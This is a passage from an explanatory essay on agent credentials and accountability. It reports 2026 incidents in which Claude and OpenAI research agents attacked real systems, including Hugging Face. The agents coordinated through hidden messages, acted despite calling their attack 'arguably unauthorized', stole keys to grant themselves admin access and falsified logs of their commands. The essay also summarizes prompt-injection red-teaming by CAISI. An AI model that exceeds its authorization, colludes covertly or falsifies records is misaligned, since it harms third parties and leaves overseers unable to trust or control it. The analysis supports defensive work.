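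The assessment also corrects Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. The company then thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident for a similar reason, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

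Any scheme in which an agent declares its intent can authenticate a false declaration. Mythos 5 could have signed the statement "I am attacking a simulated system". The signature would have been genuine and the statement false, even though the operator wasn't lying and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### Why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the OpenAI incident. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

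Many of these agents had an impossible task. They had already worked out the secret string the test asked for, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

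The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then returned to the goal. OpenAI also found that agents adopted goals from one another. When one hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

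### What a credential would have changed at the time

A valid agent credential would probably have changed very little when the agent acted, but this is an inference because none of these investigations tested it.

The agents began their attack on Hugging Face with working login credentials that other users had accidentally exposed on the internet. An agent using somebody else's credential has no reason to present its own as well. OpenAI could have made its network sign all outgoing requests automatically, but the agents sent some of their traffic through another organisation's application, which would not have added OpenAI's signature.

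If every request had carried OpenAI's signature, the traffic might have looked safer, because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. The best chance of an early warning would have been for Hugging Face's software to check the signature against the login and flag that the login belonged to an unrelated user.

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model had already identified the company it was attacking but was wrong about whether that company had agreed. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. A credential identifying Anthropic would have been less useful than a signed permission from the target's owner, with ordinary software checking it before letting the model connect. Requiring that permission would also have dealt with the shared name, since the real company would not have signed one.

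### Prompt injection

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic was steering these agents. In prompt injection, an outsider takes control of an agent without touching its key.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains the weakness. A language model generally receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one combined input, and it cannot reliably distinguish the commands from the rest. An instruction planted in a product review can therefore redirect Ana's agent while Fetcher's key signs its requests as usual.

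Replacing the key wouldn't help, because the attacker never had it. Fetcher could tell its agent to obey only instructions that Ana has signed, but that rule would be more text in the same input, and a well-written attack might override it. Fetcher would need ordinary software outside the model to enforce the rule.

In January 2025, CAISI reported tests on an agent built on a Claude model from October 2024. The agent had a legitimate task in a simulated workplace, but the material it read contained a planted instruction. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that hadn't been used to develop them.

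The model is two years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. The gap between the figures is still a warning to anyone who certifies agents. A laboratory could have certified the 11% figure, and attestation could have proved that this exact model was running, but neither would have protected a shop from an attacker who had studied the model.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five planted tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had been an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked:

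$$1-0.43^{25}>99.9999\%$$

The actual figure was much lower, so the attempts were far from independent events with a 57% chance each. Some attacks must have kept failing while others worked nearly every time. An average rate therefore doesn't show whether the dangerous actions are among the easy ones to induce, which is what matters to a shop. In CAISI's tests, attackers could often get agents to run a malicious program.

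About a year later, CAISI reported a much larger test in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so successful attacks could still have been very rare. Some models were much easier to hijack than others, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a robust model and use it against many weaker agents, even when their operators are honest and sign every request.

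### Finding the operator afterwards

Credentials are much more useful once something has gone wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that without them, an investigator may not know whom to investigate, and nobody may know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026. It had reported an attack by autonomous agents to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the two companies found the connection.

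| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–12 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | A security alert led OpenAI to unusual agent activity in its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies compared evidence |
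| 21 | OpenAI publicly disclosed its role |

On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation, but this clue to the operator became convincing only when the companies compared their findings.

If the traffic had carried a verifiable operator name and an emergency contact, Hugging Face could probably have called OpenAI at least four days earlier. That would have mattered because Hugging Face could keep the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off. The agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the day OpenAI began stopping the tests. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the family of research models by 23 July, but it later found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

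Anthropic's fourth incident took even longer to surface. It happened in January 2026, and Anthropic identified it in August, then searched about 481 million records for similar cases. If the traffic had carried its operator's name, a victim who noticed the intrusion might have complained in January.

The operator's name alone may not show which agent did what. METR found that about 7% of the records it examined contained false entries, in which agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale. But if agents can alter a record before software signs it, the signature protects the altered version. To prevent this, an operator would have to record the agents' actions from outside the environment they control.

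Blocking and revocation also have limits. Blocking all traffic identified as OpenAI's would have shut out OpenAI's staff too, unless each group of agents had its own identifier. Revoking a credential stops an agent only if it has no others, and these agents had collected many. At OpenAI they had stolen a key that let them issue themselves new administrator credentials, so investigators had to find and replace the key itself.

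### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A known operator can also be sued. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general had already issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

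California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and others under its unfair competition law, and also calls the company a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then obstructed the investigation. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

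California argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state's case doesn't depend on proving that anybody wanted to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive said in July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. A court can more easily determine what a company knew, what precautions it took and what it told the public than what 700 agents intended.

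The penalties could be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, a responsible defendant would owe $200,000, about half the value of the computing credits METR used to investigate the incident. A court might count violations very differently. The state also wants repayment of losses and an order to change OpenAI's practices, and the order could matter much more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

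Liability also affects what operators are willing to reveal. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack through its own investigation and then said so publicly. If disclosure reliably leads to lawsuits, the next operator may investigate less thoroughly or disclose less. METR acknowledges that a critical report might similarly discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. Browser makers face the same difficulty with certificate authorities because they need the authorities' own reports to discover mistakes. A court or regulator could reduce the problem by treating concealment much more severely than a reported accident.

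### Reputation and cheap identities

Lawsuits are slow, so a shop might prefer to rely on an operator's reputation. That works only if losing a reputation is expensive. Suppose a new name costs $C$ and lets a fraudster steal $\ell$ before shops stop accepting it. Each name then earns

$$\ell-C$$

and the fraudster can repeat the trick as often as it pays. If a domain costs $10 and a shop lets every newcomer spend $50 before it has checked that the payments are good, each name earns $40 and a hundred names earn $4,000. Bad reviews of the first 99 names don't affect the hundredth.

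To make the fraud unprofitable, the shop would have to limit newcomers to $10, but then an honest new operator couldn't buy Ana a $279.99 espresso machine. If ten shops each applied the $10 limit separately, the fraudster could still steal $100 with one name, so the shops would need a shared limit. A vetted identity costs a criminal more to replace, so shops could set higher limits for newcomers that have one.

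An established company has more reputation to lose, but that is weak protection against accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both had valuable reputations in July 2026. Nobody at either company decided to attack anyone, so concern for reputation could have affected only how carefully they built and monitored their tests.

An operator's good record may also come from agents configured differently from the one being judged. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service. A million harmless requests from that service would be weak evidence of how the same model behaves in a test with reduced safeguards, though both would be identified as OpenAI's. A reputation is more informative if it is tied to a particular configuration, but then it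 has to start over after every major change.

### Limits on the action itself

Loosemore recommends that when an agent presents credentials, the service check who sent it and whether that person's permission covers the exact action. The service should then apply its own limits regardless of the credentials, because a hijacked agent, unlike a well-behaved one, won't stay within its permission. He also advises services to treat a logged-in session as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a person performed the action.

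His limits on the action (caps, fresh confirmation, receipts and undo) work best in combination. Suppose a shop asks Ana to confirm any order above $50. A hijacked agent could place forty orders of $50 in an hour and spend $2,000 without triggering a single question. A daily cap of $100 prevents that, but the agent can spend another $100 the next day. The most it can spend is therefore roughly

$$\text{daily cap}\times\text{days until somebody notices}$$

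Ana could lose about $700 if she reads her receipts once a week, or about $100 if she reads them every day. She may get the $100 back if the shop accepts returns.

Other kinds of harm are harder to limit.

| Limit | Hijacked agent places orders | Hijacked agent sends Ana's address to a stranger | Agents break into a company's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Limits the loss | One message is enough | May slow the copying of data |
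| Fresh confirmation | Lets Ana refuse | Helps if the software asks before sending personal details | The intruders bypass it |
| Receipt | Reveals the fraud | Reveals it too late | The intruders' actions produce none |
| Undo | Often possible | Impossible | Can restore deleted data from a backup, but can't recall a copy |

The last column covers cases like Hugging Face's, where the agents didn't use the service as its designers intended. A confirmation screen protects only the actions that pass through it. The operator is better placed to prevent such an attack, because it can cut off network access and stop suspicious activity. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem in its tests, and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block actions while a model is running, reliably catch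 the behaviour from its incidents. An older safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

Loosemore thinks payments show that signed instructions, tight limits and proper records can work together, but he doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health, housing and complaints. Volume can be a problem in these areas even when every request is legitimate. One Dutch municipality received five times as many objections to property-tax valuations after a company launched an AI service for filing them. A spending cap has no obvious equivalent for objections, because each resident is entitled to file one and an official has to read it.
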